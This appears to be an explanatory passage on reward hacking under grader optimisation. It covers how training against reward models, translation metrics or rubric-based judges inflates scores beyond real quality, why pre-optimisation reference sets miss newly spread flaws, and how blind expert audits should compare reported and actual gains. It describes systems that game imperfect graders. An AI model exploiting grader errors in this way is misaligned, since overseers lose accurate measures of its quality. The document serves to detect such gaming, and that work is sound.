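New labels on the optimised outputs can reveal errors that all the graders share. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times at equal intervals would add βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from four to eight. They did not test this, and the formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. Even with retraining, optimisation still selects outputs that the reward model scores too highly by chance.

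Kovacs and colleagues suggest training metrics on human ratings of translations that a metric has selected. They warn that this is expensive and that the new metric might work only for the translation system and selection method used to produce those translations.

### Why the old reference set is not enough

A reference set collected before optimisation shows how often the grader agreed with experts on the old outputs. Suppose 1% of a system's answers have a flaw that the grader always passes and experts always fail, and the grader agrees with experts on 95% of the rest, so overall agreement is 94%. If training spreads the flaw to 40% of answers, agreement on the new outputs drops to 57%, but agreement on the old reference set stays at 94%.

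A set of 500 answers would contain about five with the flaw, too few for most developers to recognise a pattern. Any guarantee based on the old set also stops holding once the outputs have changed.

*Health-SCORE* (2026) trained health models with rubric-based rewards and tested them on separate criteria written by physicians, which kept the training rubric out of the evaluation. But the judge was GPT-4.1, and the evidence that it was reliable came from HealthBench's earlier validation on 60,896 examples, which did not include answers from the newly trained models.

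The organisers of the WMT translation competition warned in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) that systems trained with the evaluation metrics would get artificially high scores. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) gave a similar warning in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* about systems that use metrics to choose among translations. In both years, human evaluation superseded the automatic ranking.

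### What repeated expert audits should measure

An audit should compare the gain the grader reports with the gain experts see. The experts need to judge random samples of outputs from before and after optimisation, without knowing which system wrote them or how the grader scored them. If the grader's pass rate rises from 60% to 85% and the experts' rises from 60% to 70%, the experts see only 10 of the 25 points the grader reported. With 200 expert verdicts on each version, the margin of error on that 10-point gain is about ±9 points, so the real gain could be almost nothing or most of what the grader reported. Using the same prompts for both versions usually narrows the margin.

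Experts should also judge correctness and give an overall preference without using the rubric, because applying only its criteria will not reveal what it leaves out. Outputs that the grader wrongly passes matter more than its overall agreement with experts, because optimisation pushes the system towards them. A separate sample of the highest-scoring outputs would help to find them, and the developer should report results for each type of input where the grader is known to diverge from experts.

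Frequent audits can detect a collapse in the pass rate but not a slow decline. A developer would need about 4,400 expert verdicts at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 47%, if the checkpoints are tested on different prompts. A stronger model can monitor training between audits, as long as each audit also checks whether that model still agrees with the experts. Once a developer has used an audit to retrain the grader or choose a checkpoint, the next audit needs new outputs and new verdicts.
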